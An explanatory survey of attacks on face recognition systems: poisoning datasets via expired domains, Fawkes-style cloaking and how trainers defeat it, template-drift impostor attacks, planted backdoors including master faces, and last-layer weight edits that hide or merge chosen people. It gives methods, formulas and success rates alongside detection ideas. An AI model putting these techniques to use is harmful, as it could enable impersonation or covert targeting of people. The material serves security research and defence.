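Many public image datasets contain only a list of web addresses, each with a label, because of copyright, privacy or the cost of storage. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from those addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can buy domain names that have lapsed because their owners stopped paying for them, and put different pictures at the old addresses. People who download the dataset afterwards will get those pictures under the original labels.

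Three of the ten datasets they examined consist of faces labelled with the person's name. The last column gives the share of images hosted on domains that anyone could have bought for a total of $1,000.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
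| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |

These shares come to roughly 190, 610 and 4,400 images. To see whether anyone still downloaded the lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year. Each of the face datasets had at least three downloads a month. Researchers who use these datasets run into dead addresses. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) could retrieve only 60,882 of FaceScrub's images for *Fawkes*, a paper about a privacy tool.

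Chen and colleagues needed only 57 poisoned images for their sunglasses attack, but all 57 were labelled with the target's name. FaceScrub covers 530 people and VGG Face 2,622, so if the images on lapsed domains were spread evenly, an attacker who bought those domains would control one or two photographs of each person. The attacker would have to pick a target whose photographs happen to be on lapsed domains, perhaps a celebrity whose fan site has closed.

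The fixed labels are less of an obstacle. If an attacker puts photographs of other people wearing the trigger at web addresses listed under the target's name, those photographs will be labelled as the target, which is the mislabelling that a poison-label backdoor needs.

The people who compile a dataset can prevent such replacements by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. FaceScrub and PubFig include hashes, while VGG Face does not, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all third-party download programs ignore the hashes. Checking them also rejects images that a website has merely resized or saved in another format.

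The study tested poisoning on a model that matches pictures with captions, not on a face recognition model. Replacing 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images in the training dataset made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Carlini and colleagues also searched two captioned datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. Their results show that a stranger could cheaply get false photographs into a public face dataset, but not what those photographs would do to a vendor's model. A vendor that downloaded its copy of the dataset before the domains expired, or that uses only its own photographs, would not be exposed.

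### How Fawkes cloaks a photograph

The people in the photographs may also want to poison them, usually to avoid being recognised. Companies such as Clearview AI have scraped billions of pictures from the web to identify strangers. Shan and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, wrote the program Fawkes so that people could alter their pictures before posting them. The alteration, which they call a cloak, is hard to see but greatly changes the picture's embedding.

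1. Fawkes compares the user's photographs with those of other people in a public dataset and picks someone whose embeddings are very different. In the paper's illustration, the user is Gwyneth Paltrow and the other person is Patrick Dempsey.
2. It pairs each of the user's photographs with one of the other person's.
3. It adjusts the pixels of the user's photograph, over 1,000 rounds, to bring its embedding closer to that of the paired photograph.
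4. The user posts only the cloaked photographs.

Step 3 solves the following problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{distance}\bigl(\Phi(x_T),\ \Phi(x\oplus\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho$$

Here *x* is the user's photograph, *x*_T is the other person's, δ is the cloak and Φ is the feature extractor. The limit ρ, set at 0.007 on a standard scale of image distortion, keeps the cloak from visibly degrading the photograph.

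A company that collects the cloaked photographs will associate Paltrow's name with embeddings near Dempsey's. When a street camera photographs Paltrow, her embedding is unchanged, so the system matches it to the closest name, which is now someone else's. This works only if another person's embedding is close to hers. In one test, the protection rate (the share of new, unaltered photographs that the system failed to identify correctly) was 68% when the model covered two people and above 99% when it covered more than six.

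Cloaking leaves every label correct, as do the clean-label backdoors described earlier. Those backdoors often failed because the model could learn the target's face and ignore the trigger. A Fawkes user avoids this by altering every photograph, so the model has no unaltered picture of that face to learn from. In Shan and colleagues' tests, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photographs were uncloaked.

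The paper's best-known claim is 100% protection against the face recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. The researchers used 82 photographs of one of their team. They uploaded 50 to each service, with and without cloaks, and tested whether the service recognised the person in the other 32. Ordinary cloaks gave protection rates of 100% on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and 0% on Face++. The researchers reached 100% on all three with stronger cloaks, which they computed using a feature extractor trained to withstand small changes to an image.

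A test with one person and 32 photographs is too small to support a claim about people in general. Even if the photographs were independent trials, a service that failed on all 32 could still have a true recognition rate of up to about 9%. Amazon's service also does not train a network on its customers' photographs, so the cloaks corrupted a gallery but did not change Amazon's model.

Altered photographs can also protect people from recognition when a company does train on them. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons (2021)* describes an experiment on the WebFace dataset in which only the protected people's photographs were poisoned. The trained model identified those people correctly 8% of the time, half the rate with an earlier poisoning method.

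### The trainer moves second

Once a company has copied a picture, the user can't change its cloak, but the company can keep the picture for years and choose its model later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that Fawkes and every tool like it fail for this reason.

One experiment tested Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool, on the FaceScrub dataset. Twenty people in the dataset were each treated in turn as the user, with all of that person's online photographs cloaked. The system identified the person in a new photograph by finding the stored photograph with the closest embedding. The tools worked against an ordinary feature extractor, with an error rate between 55% and 77% for people who used cloaks and 8% for people who did not.

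Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then tested a company that adapts to cloaking. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so anyone can run them on photographs of other people. The researchers cloaked the photographs of half the people in FaceScrub and retrained the extractor on the cloaked and original versions, labelled with the same names. The extractor learned to give a face nearly the same embedding with or without a cloak. The error rate for people who cloaked their photographs was then no higher than for anyone else. A separate detector found 99.8% of cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. Police could use such a detector to single out people who try to hide from face recognition.

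A company that knows nothing about these tools could also defeat them by waiting for a better model. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on the model it was designed against. The April 2021 update raised the error rate to 100% on its new target and worked on several other models, but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had retrained on faces. Updating the tool did not protect old pictures either. When a user had cloaked half their photographs with the first version of Fawkes and half with the update, the error rate on the model that the update targeted was only 6%.

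The release dates support the argument for waiting less strongly than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tests show that a cloak can fail on a model its designers did not aim at, whatever the model's age. The company still benefits from moving second, because it can try one model after another on the pictures it has stored, while the user has one attempt and never learns whether it worked.

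A company can resist cloaks without making its system less accurate for everyone else. It can run its most accurate model first and use the resistant one only when the first has low confidence. The researchers set up their system so that this happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs. The company could also use only pictures posted before cloaking tools existed.

The experiments were easier for the company than real life in some ways, because the photographs were already cropped and aligned and only one person at a time used a cloak. But they were also stricter, because recognition counted as a failure whenever the right name was not ranked first, whereas a detective might look through 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who want protection from face recognition need legislation.

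Shan and colleagues had acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof. In an interview with UChicago CS, his department's news service, team member Ben Zhao said he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would keep a significant role in the long run.

### Cloaking tools in 2026

People can still download Fawkes, but BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) says it is unclear how well it works against modern AI tools. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly a million downloads of Fawkes but observes that few people regularly use such tools. One reason is that the changes are visible enough to spoil a picture someone wants to show off.

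AuraMask therefore makes the changes visible and attractive. Its 40 filters imitate popular Instagram ones while moving the photo's embedding away from the person's own. Participants in a 630-person study found the filters significantly more acceptable than earlier cloaks. Against open-source recognition models, the filters worked better than Fawkes and at least about as well as LowKey. Lagogiannis and colleagues say such tools are meant to evade recognition or buy time, and they concede much of what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued by not promising permanent protection.

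Protection also weakens when the user of a recognition system looks beyond the top match. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image (2026)* reports that AdvCloak, an earlier tool, kept the right person out of first place 66% of the time and out of the top five 55% of the time, averaged over six recognition models.

None of this updates the 2020 test on commercial services, so someone who installs Fawkes today has little evidence of whether it works against them. Cloaking is a limited problem for a police force. It can hide a person whose only gallery photographs come from the web, but it does nothing to a custody photograph that the police took themselves. Shan and colleagues likewise expected cloaking to have less effect on agencies with legal access to photographs.

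### Moving a stored template towards an attacker

Some systems keep adding to their galleries while in use. Ageing, beards and lighting change how a face looks, so a system may store a new photograph each time it accepts someone. A person's stored samples are called their template. Apple's Face ID updates templates this way. According to *SoK*, US border authorities add photographs of arriving foreign travellers to a larger government database as reference images.

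*Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, describes how an impostor could exploit these updates to make somebody else's template permanently match the impostor as well. The impostor has one photograph of the victim and access to the camera, and in the main version of the attack also knows the feature extractor.

1. On a computer, the impostor designs a series of coloured glasses frames. The first hardly changes the impostor's own embedding, and each later one moves it closer to the victim's.
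2. The impostor practises on photographs of other people to estimate which frame will be just enough for the system to accept. In the experiments, this estimate was right about 80% of the time.
3. The impostor wears that frame in front of the camera. If the system rejects it, the impostor tries a stronger one.
4. The system accepts the face as the victim's and adds the photograph to the template, which now reaches a little further towards the impostor.
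5. The impostor repeats the process with frames that need to do less and less, until the system accepts the impostor's bare face.

How long this takes depends on the matching rule. Suppose embeddings lie along a line, with the victim's ten stored photographs at 0 and the impostor's bare face at 1.3, and the system accepts faces within a distance of 0.9. If the system compares a new face with the nearest stored photograph, a single accepted photograph at 0.8 is enough, because the bare face is 0.5 away from it. If the system uses the average of the stored photographs, that one photograph moves the average only to 0.07. If the impostor always presents a face 0.8 beyond the current average, the system will accept the bare face after the seventh photograph.

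Lovisotto and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of impostors and victims, with each template starting with ten photographs. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the photographs showing the impostor without glasses. The ranges cover three feature extractors.

| Matching rule | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
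|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stored photographs | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Nearest stored photograph | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Boundary learned from the stored photographs | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The victim would notice little, because the system still accepted their face almost as often as before. In earlier attacks of this kind, the impostor's photographs replaced the victim's, which locked the victim out and would probably have led them to enrol again.

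Success rates dropped to between 5% and 30% when the impostor had to design the glasses with a different feature extractor from the system's, as would normally happen with a commercial product. The researchers also added the glasses to existing photographs digitally instead of having anyone wear a printed pair. Xue and colleagues' physical triggers lost most of their effect at difficult angles and in bad light, and these glasses have to place an embedding much more precisely.

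Lovisotto and colleagues also found a way to detect the attack. Genuine updates scatter around the victim's average embedding, whereas the impostor's all lie in the impostor's direction, so the system can measure the angle between each update and the next and reject updates whose directions are too similar. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, both rates were 5–8%, rising to 11–15% when the genuine updates showed people in glasses or sunglasses. The check caught more than 99% of attacks by the second attempt. But it needs two updates to compare, and under the nearest-photograph rule many impostors would already have got in after one.

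### What a vendor can do that outsiders cannot

The buyer of an expired domain is the only one of these outsiders likely to affect the weights of a model that a police force receives. That buyer does not know which vendors will download the pictures, what else those vendors will train on, or whether the finished model contains the backdoor. A vendor knows all of this, and can test the model and retrain it if the backdoor is weak or accuracy drops.

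Someone who cloaks their photographs can hide only themselves, and only from a gallery built with those photographs. By contrast, Zehavi and colleagues' weight edit makes a model fail to recognise a chosen person without anyone altering a picture. An impostor who corrupts a template gains access as one person on one system, and loses it if the victim deletes the template and enrols again. A backdoor in the feature extractor would remain after re-enrolment and would also affect every other customer who received the same model.

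Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' point about the advantage of moving second also applies here. The vendor trains after the public has supplied its photographs, so an honest vendor can check hashes, filter out suspicious images and train the model to resist cloaks. A dishonest vendor can use the same advantage to add its own poison after the checks. A buyer can demand control over data sources in the contract, but if only the vendor runs the checks, those checks protect the buyer only from outsiders.

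## Backdoors in models that compare faces they were never trained on

A poisoned closed-set model outputs the wrong name. An open-set model outputs only embeddings, so a backdoor in one has to change the position of a face's embedding relative to other embeddings.

### Three ways to move an embedding

Let *f*(*a*) be the embedding of an ordinary photograph of person *a*, and *f*(*a* + *t*) that of a photograph of the same person with the trigger *t*. The system declares a match when the similarity of two embeddings is at least the threshold τ. Researchers have tried three backdoor designs.

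| Design | What the attacker plants | For whom it holds |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | similarity of *f*(*a* + *t*) and *f*(*v*) ≥ τ | One impostor *a* and one victim *v*, both chosen before training |
| All-to-one | similarity of *f*(*a* + *t*) and *f*(*b* + *t*) ≥ τ | Any two people *a* and *b* who both show the trigger |
| Master face | similarity of *f*(*a* + *t*) and *f*(*b*) ≥ τ | Any enrolled person *b*, photographed normally |

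The attacker can still use false names to plant such a backdoor, because large-margin training pulls each photograph's embedding towards the centre of the person named on its label. Suppose Bruce Lee's embedding lies 30 degrees from his own centre and 109 degrees from Rowan Atkinson's. If the attacker adds a checkerboard to a photograph of Lee and labels it as Atkinson, its loss with the usual ArcFace settings is about 103, compared with 0.24 for the correctly labelled image in the earlier example. Training can reduce that loss by changing the extractor's weights until the checkerboard moves Lee's embedding towards Atkinson's centre. The developer later discards the centres, but the altered weights stay in the file the customer receives.

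Some closed-set attacks have no equivalent for extractors. In the Trojan attack, as Unnervik describes it, the attacker reconstructs a face for each name a finished model can output, then retrains the model on these faces with and without a trigger. An extractor has no outputs labelled with names, so the attacker has nothing to reconstruct the faces from. In his review of earlier attacks by other groups, Unnervik lists only one that its designers tested in fully open-set form, Li and colleagues' flickering lamp, which leaves the model unaltered.

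### One impostor and one victim

For a one-to-one attack, the attacker picks an impostor and a victim who both appear in the training set. The attacker copies the impostor's photographs, adds the trigger to the copies and relabels them as the victim. The originals keep their correct label, so the network also learns to recognise the impostor without the trigger. Unnervik used CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of almost 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 celebrities. It has about 50 photographs per person on average, so the poisoned copies for a typical impostor would make up about one image in ten thousand.

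Unnervik and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in many copies of FaceNet, a standard face network. With a large checkerboard as the trigger, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on average. With a small square, the average was 39.4%, and results varied by 43 percentage points either way. This wide spread suggests that many networks learned the backdoor either well or hardly at all. Accuracy on clean photographs was about 84% with either trigger, compared with about 86% for a network without a backdoor.

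The small square is harder to learn because two almost identical photographs of the impostor must produce very different embeddings. The network must become highly sensitive to a few pixels while ignoring ordinary changes of similar size elsewhere. Unnervik and colleagues extended the training from about 100 passes through the data to as many as 500. They then kept only the networks that scored at least 80% on the attack, on clean photographs in general, and on clean photographs of the impostor and the victim. This left 23 networks with the large trigger and 6 with the small one. A dishonest vendor could also train repeatedly and deliver only a network in which the backdoor works, so the average of 39% understates the danger from such a vendor.

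Le Roux and colleagues do not count one-to-one attacks as truly open-set, because both people have to be in the training data. The attack works for someone with a fixed victim in mind, such as a person who plans to cross borders for years on one passport. It does not help an intruder who only learns later who is enrolled.

The choice of impostor and victim may also matter. Biometrics researchers call people who are easy to imitate "lambs" and people who are good at passing as others "wolves". Unnervik suggests that lambs would make ideal victims and wolves ideal impostors. A vendor can measure who belongs to each group before choosing the pair, while someone who only contributes photographs would have to guess or test another model.

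### One region for everyone wearing the trigger

An all-to-one attack works even when the person wearing the trigger was never in the training data. As in the closed-set attack, the attacker labels photographs of many different people, all wearing the trigger, as one target person. The trained model then maps anyone wearing the trigger to a region of the embedding space reserved for it.

The target is normally absent from the user's gallery, so at first a person wearing the trigger matches nobody. An accomplice therefore has to enrol while wearing the trigger, which stores an embedding from the reserved region that later wearers can match. At an office, the accomplice could be an employee having a badge photograph taken. A passport gate is harder to attack because the trigger would have to be in the passport photograph.

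Le Roux and colleagues were the first to show this attack on extractors trained with large-margin losses. They took five different networks already trained on 5.8 million photographs of 85,742 people and trained them further on poisoned data. They poisoned 5% of the photographs when they used false labels, but when they kept the labels correct, they added the trigger to 30% of the target's own photographs, or about 20 images for a person with an average number of photographs.

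The attack was tested on seven standard benchmarks, using pairs of photographs of different people with the trigger in both photographs. The table gives the range of attack success rates.

| Trigger | Networks | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square of random noise | 5 | 100% | 0.1–13.7% |
| Stripes over the whole face | 5 | 100% | 6.0–83.8% |
| Computed pattern in the shape of a mask | 1 | 100% | 100% |

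The noise square covers less than 2% of the aligned face image and can appear anywhere on it. The attack practically failed when the poisoned images kept their correct labels. Its success rate reached 13.7% on one network, which had also become much less accurate on ordinary faces, and never exceeded 7.3% on the other four. Clean-label attacks are therefore weak against models that compare unfamiliar faces, as they are against closed-set models.

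The mask's 100% result with correct labels is weak evidence of a backdoor, because Le Roux and colleagues computed the mask's pattern on clean networks, much as one computes an adversarial example. They also tested a purely adversarial mask of the same shape on five clean extractors, and different people wearing it matched each other at least 99.5% of the time. An attacker with an accomplice may therefore not need to tamper with the model. Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor gains little over this simpler attack, but suggest that it may allow a smaller and less conspicuous trigger. The noise square supports this suggestion, since a random patch of that size has no special effect on a clean network.

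Ordinary testing did not distinguish the backdoored extractors from clean ones. One benchmark measured how often each network rejected genuine pairs when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000. With the noise square planted through false labels, three of the five networks rejected more genuine pairs than their clean versions did, and two rejected fewer. The rejection rate rose most in MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones, from 15.3% to 20.1%. A buyer who didn't have the clean version would have no reason to attribute that rate to a backdoor.

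These tests added the triggers digitally. Le Roux and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered by a beige sticky note. It worked every time in digital tests and up to 70% of the time when people held a real note in front of a complete face recognition system.

The attack could also be used to evade a watchlist, which they did not test. Anyone who wears the trigger moves into the reserved region and so away from their own stored photograph. A wanted person could therefore wear it to avoid a match, without an accomplice or access to the gallery. The checkerboard had the same effect on Lee in the one-to-one example.

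### How much poison the reserved region needs

Le Roux and colleagues repeated the false-label attack on MobileFaceNet at decreasing poison rates, using the noise square. Each training batch held 1,024 photographs, so the poison rate also determined how many poisoned photographs a typical batch contained. The middle two columns follow from the dataset and batch sizes.

| Poison rate | Poisoned photographs, about | Per batch, about | Attack success rate |
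|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 1% | 58,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 29,000 | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | 5,800 | 1 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | 2,900 | 1 in every 2 batches | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 580 | 1 in every 10 batches | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack's success rate drops sharply when the share of poisoned training images falls from 0.05% to 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to having less than one poisoned image per batch, but the attack still worked almost perfectly with one poisoned image in every two batches. Success was slightly lower at 0.1% than at 0.05%, which suggests that results vary by a few points between training runs. The experiment covers only one network and one trigger, so the threshold could differ with a larger trigger or a different training schedule.

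The poison rate alone does not determine whether a backdoor attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor with 57 sunglasses images, also about 0.01% of their dataset. But their trigger covered much more of the face, and their model only had to output one of 1,283 names.

Even 2,900 photographs are a tiny part of the dataset, but they are all labelled with one person's name. The average person in the data has 68 photographs, so the target would have more than 40 times as many as usual. Le Roux and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of photographs per person. This would make the attack much harder for someone who only supplies data, but a dishonest vendor could ignore the limit.

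### The Master Key backdoor

An intruder would gain most from a face that matches everybody's, because they would need neither an accomplice nor a victim chosen in advance. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* describes how a dishonest trainer can build this backdoor into one kind of open-set model. The trigger is the attacker's own face, so there is no accessory for an official to notice or remove.

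The model is a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and outputs the probability that they show the same person. Two identical copies of a feature extractor each turn one photograph into 1,792 numbers. The network subtracts one list from the other and ignores the signs. Two more layers convert the 1,792 differences into a probability, and anything above 0.5 counts as a match. These comparison layers replace the cosine formula and contain about 7.3 million trainable weights.

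The researchers, at the University of Siena, planted and tested the backdoor as follows.

1. They took photographs from the VGGFace2 dataset and removed 564 people who also appear in the test data. This left 8,077 people and 2.9 million photographs, from which they formed more than 20 million pairs. Half the pairs showed the same person twice.
2. In 1% of the pairs, they replaced one photograph with one of ten photographs of the attacker and labelled the pair as the same person.
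3. They trained only the comparison layers and left the pretrained extractor unchanged.
4. They took three new photographs of the attacker with other cameras, lighting and poses, and compared each with one photograph of every person in two test sets. LFW, a collection of still images, contains 5,749 people, and YTF, taken from YouTube videos, contains 1,595.

Each of the three researchers played the attacker in the LFW tests, but the published YTF results are for only one researcher. The table shows how often the attacker passed as an enrolled person, including when 2% and 3% of the pairs were poisoned.

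| Poisoned pairs | LFW, one attempt | LFW, three attempts | YTF, one attempt | YTF, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 2.6–3.2% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 56.1–79.3% | 83.8–86.2% | 67.8–83.4% | 90.3% |
| 2% | 81.8–97.3% | 94.7–98.7% | 90.2–98.0% | 99.2% |
| 3% | 85.1–98.2% | 98.9–99.1% | 91.5–98.9% | 99.5% |

With 1% of the pairs poisoned, accuracy on ordinary LFW pairs was 93.5% to 94.3%, compared with 94.5% for the clean model. The 56.1% result came from a side-view photograph, while most of the ten training photographs showed that researcher from the front. An attacker could presumably improve on it by including more side views.

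The three attempts help less than they would if they were independent. For the researcher with the side view, independent attempts would have succeeded against 97.5% of the people in LFW, but the measured figure was 86.2%. The attack evidently fails against some enrolled faces whichever photograph is used. An attacker who can choose among several identities could try another one.

The experiment has two limitations as evidence about current products. First, the clean model was a poor recogniser, making errors on 5.5% of LFW pairs, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% for the clean extractors in the experiments of Le Roux and colleagues. Second, the whole backdoor is in the comparison layers, because the extractor never changed. A system that compares embeddings with the cosine formula has no such layers.

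### Why large-margin extractors resisted master faces

Le Roux and colleagues tried to plant master faces in their five extractors by two methods. In one, they added a trigger to some of the training photographs and shuffled the labels of those photographs at random, with the aim of placing the triggered embeddings near everybody's. In the other, they left the labels correct and added a term to the loss:

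$$L=L_{\text{face}}+\frac{\lambda}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert e_i-e'_j\rVert$$

Here *L*_face is the ordinary large-margin loss, the *eᵢ* are the embeddings of the *n* ordinary photographs in a batch, and the *e′ⱼ* are the embeddings of the *m* photographs with the trigger. The extra term is the average distance between the two groups of embeddings, and its weight λ was 0.7. Only someone who controls the training can add this term.

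Neither method worked well. Le Roux and colleagues report an average success rate of 15.2% with stripes over the whole face, and at most 9.4% with patches. In their detailed results, however, 15.2% is the highest single figure, not the average. The backdoored GhostFaceNetV2, the least accurate of the five networks, reached it on one benchmark and averaged 6.4% over all seven. This network also misjudged about 7% of ordinary pairs on the benchmark where the attack reached 15.2%, so the trigger probably did not cause some of those matches.

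One patch result, 10.6%, exceeds the stated maximum, but it comes from a network whose training failed. That network still scored 99.3% on LFW but did little better than guessing on the larger IJB-B benchmark.

Geometry suggests why a master face is so hard to build. The following calculation is an idealised illustration and does not describe any of the tested networks. Suppose every embedding has length 1, the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the gallery holds *n* templates *t*₁, …, *tₙ* that are all perpendicular to one another. For any embedding *u* of length 1, the squares of its similarities to perpendicular templates cannot add up to more than 1:

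$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u\cdot t_i)^2\le 1$$

This is Pythagoras' theorem in many dimensions. Each template that *u* matches contributes at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum, so *u* can match at most 11 templates (1/0.09 ≈ 11.1). In 512 dimensions, up to 512 templates can be perpendicular to each other, and a perfect master face would match about 2% of them. With a threshold of 0.5, it would match only 4.

A good extractor produces templates for different people that are fairly close to perpendicular, though not exactly so. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.09 of zero, and large-margin training pushes different people's templates apart. This limit does not apply to an all-to-one attack, because the triggered faces have to match only each other.

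The limit disappears if the templates are close together. If every pair of strangers in the gallery has a similarity of 0.09, an embedding that points in the templates' average direction has a similarity of at least 0.3 to every template, however many there are. An extractor that spreads faces unevenly is therefore more vulnerable, which fits the finding that the attack worked best on the least accurate network. The calculation does not prove that master faces are impossible in large-margin extractors, and Le Roux and colleagues claim only that they are hard to achieve with the available methods.

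The shuffled labels did plant a different backdoor. On three of the networks, a face with the trigger matched an ordinary face at most 0.1% of the time, but two faces with the trigger matched each other 95.5% to 100% of the time, as in an all-to-one attack. This is probably because nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so the network can do no better than give all triggered photographs the same embedding, at a similar distance from everybody. An attacker who fails to build a master face may therefore still have a usable backdoor if an accomplice can enrol with the trigger.

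The Siamese network avoids the geometric limit because its comparison layers can learn an exception. As a simplified example, suppose one of the 1,792 numbers is 5 for the attacker and close to 0 for almost everyone else. The layers can learn to accept a pair when all the differences are small, and also when that one difference is about 5. The cosine formula has no weights, so it cannot learn such a rule. Users who compute the cosine themselves from stored embeddings are therefore safe from a backdoor in the comparison layers. If the vendor's matching software is a sealed program that returns only a score, users cannot tell whether it applies the formula or a trained network.

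## Models altered to miss, confuse or secretly search for chosen people

The Master Key backdoor responds to the attacker's own face, but it depends on trained comparison layers. Zehavi and colleagues instead modify the feature extractor, adding backdoors that respond to natural faces. Their altered models make errors about people the attacker chose, without those people having to wear, show or do anything.

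The attack has two forms. Shattering makes a model treat two photographs of one chosen person as showing different people. Merging makes it treat photographs of two chosen people as showing the same person.

Zehavi and colleagues edited the weights of a finished model, without poisoning any data or doing any training. The edited file has the same layers and size as the original and no record of how its weights were produced, so a buyer cannot tell whether such a behaviour came from training or from a later edit. Inspecting the training data would reveal nothing wrong. A calculation on the last layer's weights exposes the simplest version of the edit, but Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version that evades this check.

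### From random search to a single calculation

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, described an earlier way to edit a face recognition model so that it lets in one impostor. They assumed that an intruder has broken into the computer that runs the system. The intruder picks one layer of the network, randomly changes some of its weights, and tests each altered network on a set of photographs. The intruder then starts the next round from the version that most often accepts the impostor as the victim, unless that version has lost more than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on everyone else. The attack uses no trigger. The search takes many rounds, and Zehavi and colleagues put its average success rate at only about 37%.

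Zehavi and colleagues' own method replaces the search with a calculation that takes almost no time. The attacker needs a copy of the model and some photographs of each chosen person. They assumed that the attacker has no photographs of anyone else, does not know the threshold or who will be in the gallery, and changes only the last layer. A vendor could easily meet these requirements in a few hours.

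### Shattering one person

The last layer of a feature extractor usually multiplies the numbers from the layer before it, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*. The result *Wh* is the embedding. Photographs of one person give embeddings that form a narrow cone around an average direction. Let *u* be that direction for the person the attacker wants to hide, scaled to length 1. The attacker replaces the weights with

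$$W'=(I-uu^{\mathsf T})\,W$$

where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The new weights produce the same embeddings as before, except that the part of each embedding lying along *u* is gone. Mathematicians call this operation a projection. It flattens the space of embeddings along one direction, as a shadow at noon flattens a solid object.

The chosen person's photographs share the part of their embeddings that lies along *u*. Without it, only the small differences between the photographs remain, and these point in all directions. Because the cosine formula ignores length, these differences count as much as full-sized embeddings would.

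For example, in three dimensions, suppose *u* points straight up and two photographs of the person have embeddings that are each 10 degrees from *u* and a quarter turn apart around it.

| | First photograph | Second photograph | Similarity | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (0.17, 0, 0.98) | (0, 0.17, 0.98) | 0.97 | 14° |
| After the edit | (0.17, 0, 0) | (0, 0.17, 0) | 0 | 90° |

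The two photographs match under any sensible threshold before the edit, but afterwards they are as unlike as photographs of two strangers. In three dimensions, another pair of photographs might lie on the same side of *u* and stay close together. This is rare in 512 dimensions because random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the 90-degree angle in the example is typical.

Everyone else's embeddings barely move. Zehavi and colleagues derive a formula for two embeddings, *a* and *b*, that are equally far from the flattened direction. If φ is the angle each makes with the plane perpendicular to *u*, like a latitude on a globe, and *a′* and *b′* are the embeddings after the edit, then

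$$1-\cos(a',b')=\frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{\cos^2\varphi}$$

In the example, φ is 80 degrees and cos²φ is 0.03, so the cosine distance grows from 0.03 to 1. For an unrelated person, whose direction is effectively random, cos²φ averages 511/512, so the distance between two photographs of that person grows only from 0.3 to about 0.3006.

### Merging two people

To merge two people, the attacker removes the part of every embedding that lies along the difference between the two people's average directions. Suppose one person's embeddings centre on (1, 0, 0) and the other's on (0, 1, 0), 90 degrees apart. The difference is (1, −1, 0), and removing the part along it moves both centres to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the angle between them becomes zero.

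The merged cone is wider than either original because the common centre has a length of only 0.71, while the differences between individual photographs have kept their size. Both people started at a latitude of 45 degrees relative to the flattened direction, where cos²φ is 0.5, so cosine distances double according to the formula above. Two photographs at a distance of 0.2 would end up at 0.4, and some pairs would no longer match.

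Zehavi and colleagues correct this by also stretching the space along the common centre by a factor of about 1.41, which restores the centre's length. Stretching it more would narrow the cone further but distort other people's embeddings more. The stretch is another multiplication, so the attacker can fold it into the same last layer.

Two merged people can each pass as the other at any time. The one-to-one attack on Atkinson worked in one direction, letting Lee pass as Atkinson only with the checkerboard.

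### What the edits did to FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues ran the attacks on two public versions of FaceNet, trained on different datasets. They took the people to be shattered or merged from a separate collection of celebrity photographs. They calculated the edit from 90% of each person's photographs and tested it on the remaining 10%. They measured accuracy on other people with LFW and SLLFW, a harder variant in which the different-person pairs look alike. Each row of the table averages the results of 100 attacks on randomly chosen people.

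| Training data | Test data | Accuracy before | After shattering | Shattered pairs that no longer matched | After merging | Merged pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

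They then applied the shattering attack to ten celebrities whom the model should recognise easily, including Leonardo DiCaprio and Emma Watson, using a separate copy of the model for each. For each celebrity, between 97.02% and 98.31% of the pairs of photographs no longer matched. Accuracy on other people never fell by more than 0.10 percentage points.

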